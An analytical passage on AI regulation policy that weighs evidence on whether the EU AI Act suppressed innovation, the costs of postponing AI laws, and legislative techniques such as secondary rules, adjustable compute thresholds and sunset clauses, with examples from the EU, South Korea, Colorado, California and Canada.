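*Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?* (Tomić and Dragičević, 2026) examines the AI Act using applications to the European Patent Office. In 2021, the year the Commission proposed the Act, AI patent applications from the EU were 97.9% above their 2016–20 average, compared with 78.6% for the United States and 102.3% for the rest of the world. Tomić and Dragičević conclude that the EU's rules did not suppress innovation.

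The AI part of that conclusion is weak. The study has one year of data after the proposal and none after the law, and applications filed in 2021 often describe research done before the proposal that April. The EU is 3.8 percentage points ahead of a weighted mix of other countries built to resemble it, but the same test gives a similar result more than half the time for countries that had no such law. The study's estimate that regulation explains only about 2% of the gap between EU and American research spending rests on a general index of product market rules, which provides little evidence about AI.

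One argument is that patenting follows the build-up of policy announcements more than the date of a law. For privacy technology, a running count of EU policy documents predicts patents well, and adding the GDPR's start date barely improves the prediction. But a running count can only go up, and patents also rise in a growing field, so any steadily rising number would have done quite well in that regression.

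Forecasts of losses have the opposite bias. Crenshaw, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, cites a projection that Colorado would lose 40,000 jobs by 2030 because of its 2024 act, and the Chamber's own extrapolation that 92,000 jobs would be lost nationwide. Both figures come from an economic model and depend on what its users assume about compliance costs. The act never applied in its original form, so nobody can check the forecasts.

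Better data may not soon show what delay gained or cost. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026) reports that very large deals made up about 73% of the value of AI investment worldwide. IT infrastructure seems to have taken 65% of European AI venture capital in 2025, but only 28% when the count is limited to EU members. A single funding round in Paris could therefore hide any effect of a law on these figures. *Challenges in assessing the impacts of regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Gibson and Tang, 2025) adds that the costs and benefits of AI regulation are both highly uncertain.

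No study directly compares countries that passed an AI law early with countries that kept one pending. Judging by the available evidence, a demanding law probably reduces some investment at first. Postponing the law delays its costs but prolongs uncertainty about the rules. Vendors of hiring software in the EU spent the first half of 2026 preparing for a deadline that might not take effect, and South Korean firms still lack detailed rules for duties already in force. A firm decision not to legislate would at least have spared these companies that uncertainty.

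Postponement can also discourage spending that legislators want. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of about five years of research, reports that safety and fairness staff use existing and expected laws to persuade their managers to fund their work. They used the EU AI Act this way before it applied. That argument is harder to make once a legislature has moved a date. *EU Dependence on U.S. Technology* (2026), from the Spanish research foundation Funcas, acknowledges that more time would give firms a clearer path to compliance, but warns that postponement would weaken the EU's ability to set rules that the rest of the world adopts. This has already happened with South Korea, which cited the EU's slipping timetable when it chose its grace period.

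### Ways to legislate early and keep room for change

Legislators who act before they know enough can write laws that are easy to correct. The cases include five techniques for doing this, and all but the sunset clause now have a track record.

| Technique | Example | Who makes the change | Weakness so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secondary rules | South Korea's decree and notices | Ministry | Key notices missing nine months after the start |
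| Adjustable threshold | The EU's 10^25 operations | Commission | Unchanged in spring 2026, though widely thought outdated |
| Code of practice | The EU's code for AI models | AI Office, with companies and others | Voluntary, and published three weeks before the duties began |
| Review clause | California's yearly advice on definitions | Legislature | Nobody has to act on the advice |
| Sunset clause | Colorado's 60 days to correct a violation, until 2030 | Nobody, since it ends by itself | Not yet tested |

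These records mostly describe rules that came late, and METR's figures show how little time there is to act. If the time horizons METR measures double every 3.6 months, they grow about tenfold between one annual review and the next. A legislature can manage about one review a year at most, so numbers that describe the technology belong in secondary rules, with a date by which the ministry must confirm or change them.

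A requirement to test for bias does not go out of date when models improve, and neither does liability. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report*, recommend liability when there is uncertainty because the law need not say in advance which precautions a developer should take. They also warn that exempting companies from liability is risky while so little is known about which measures work. The objection to liability is that companies learn what the law demands only when a court tells them, and a small company may not survive the lawsuit.

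Jacob Gersen's *Temporary Legislation* (2007) argues that laws with an end date suit newly recognised risks, because legislators can pass a first version and vote again once they know more. Sofia Ranchordás's *Constitutional Sunsets and Experimental Legislation* (2014) distinguishes laws that simply expire from experimental laws, which apply to a limited group for a limited time so that officials can compare results before extending them. Few governments in these cases have used experimental laws to impose duties. They have used them mainly to relax rules, as in the British plan to let companies test products under lighter ones. An experiment that made fifty large employers test their hiring software for two years would have produced the cost figures that the European Commission lacked in 2025.

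Sunset clauses have worked less well in practice than in theory. Colorado passed the first general state sunset law in 1976, requiring regulatory agencies to justify their existence periodically. Most other states copied it within about five years, but several later suspended or repealed their reviews, which took a lot of work and closed few agencies. Congress put an end date on many of the surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001, made most of them permanent in 2006, and let the last few lapse only in 2020. Renewal became routine in both cases. Rebecca Kysar's *Lasting Legislation* (2011) adds that each expiry date gives lobbyists another chance to bargain. AI companies had considerable influence on the first round of lawmaking in Brussels, Denver and Sacramento, and a sunset clause would guarantee them a second round.

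A sunset clause on a whole framework statute would also repeat the worst feature of postponement, because a company that expects a duty to expire in three years has good reason to do the minimum and wait.

Colorado's clause avoids this problem by setting an end date for the leniency. In 2030 the law becomes stricter unless legislators vote to keep the 60 days, so companies know what happens if nothing changes. South Korea instead announced a grace period of "at least" a year, which the ministry can lengthen without a vote.

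Flexible powers also have a drawback for parliaments, because a minister who can extend a law's scope can narrow it just as easily. Canadian members of parliament complained that their government wanted a shell to fill in later. The EU's solution is better than most. When the Commission changes the compute threshold, either Parliament or the Council can block the change within three months. This keeps elected bodies in charge without making them redraft the law. Such a veto will not help where the government has a loyal majority, as it usually does in Canada and Britain.

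Companies also complain that they can't plan around a rule that a ministry may soon rewrite. Drafters can address much of this problem by specifying in the statute who is covered and leaving the methods to secondary rules. A bank would then know that its lending software falls under the law, even if the required test changes. A minimum notice period, perhaps six months between publishing a changed rule and applying it, would address most of the rest. South Korea and Canada left the question of who is covered more open than they needed to, while California fixed even its compute threshold in the statute.
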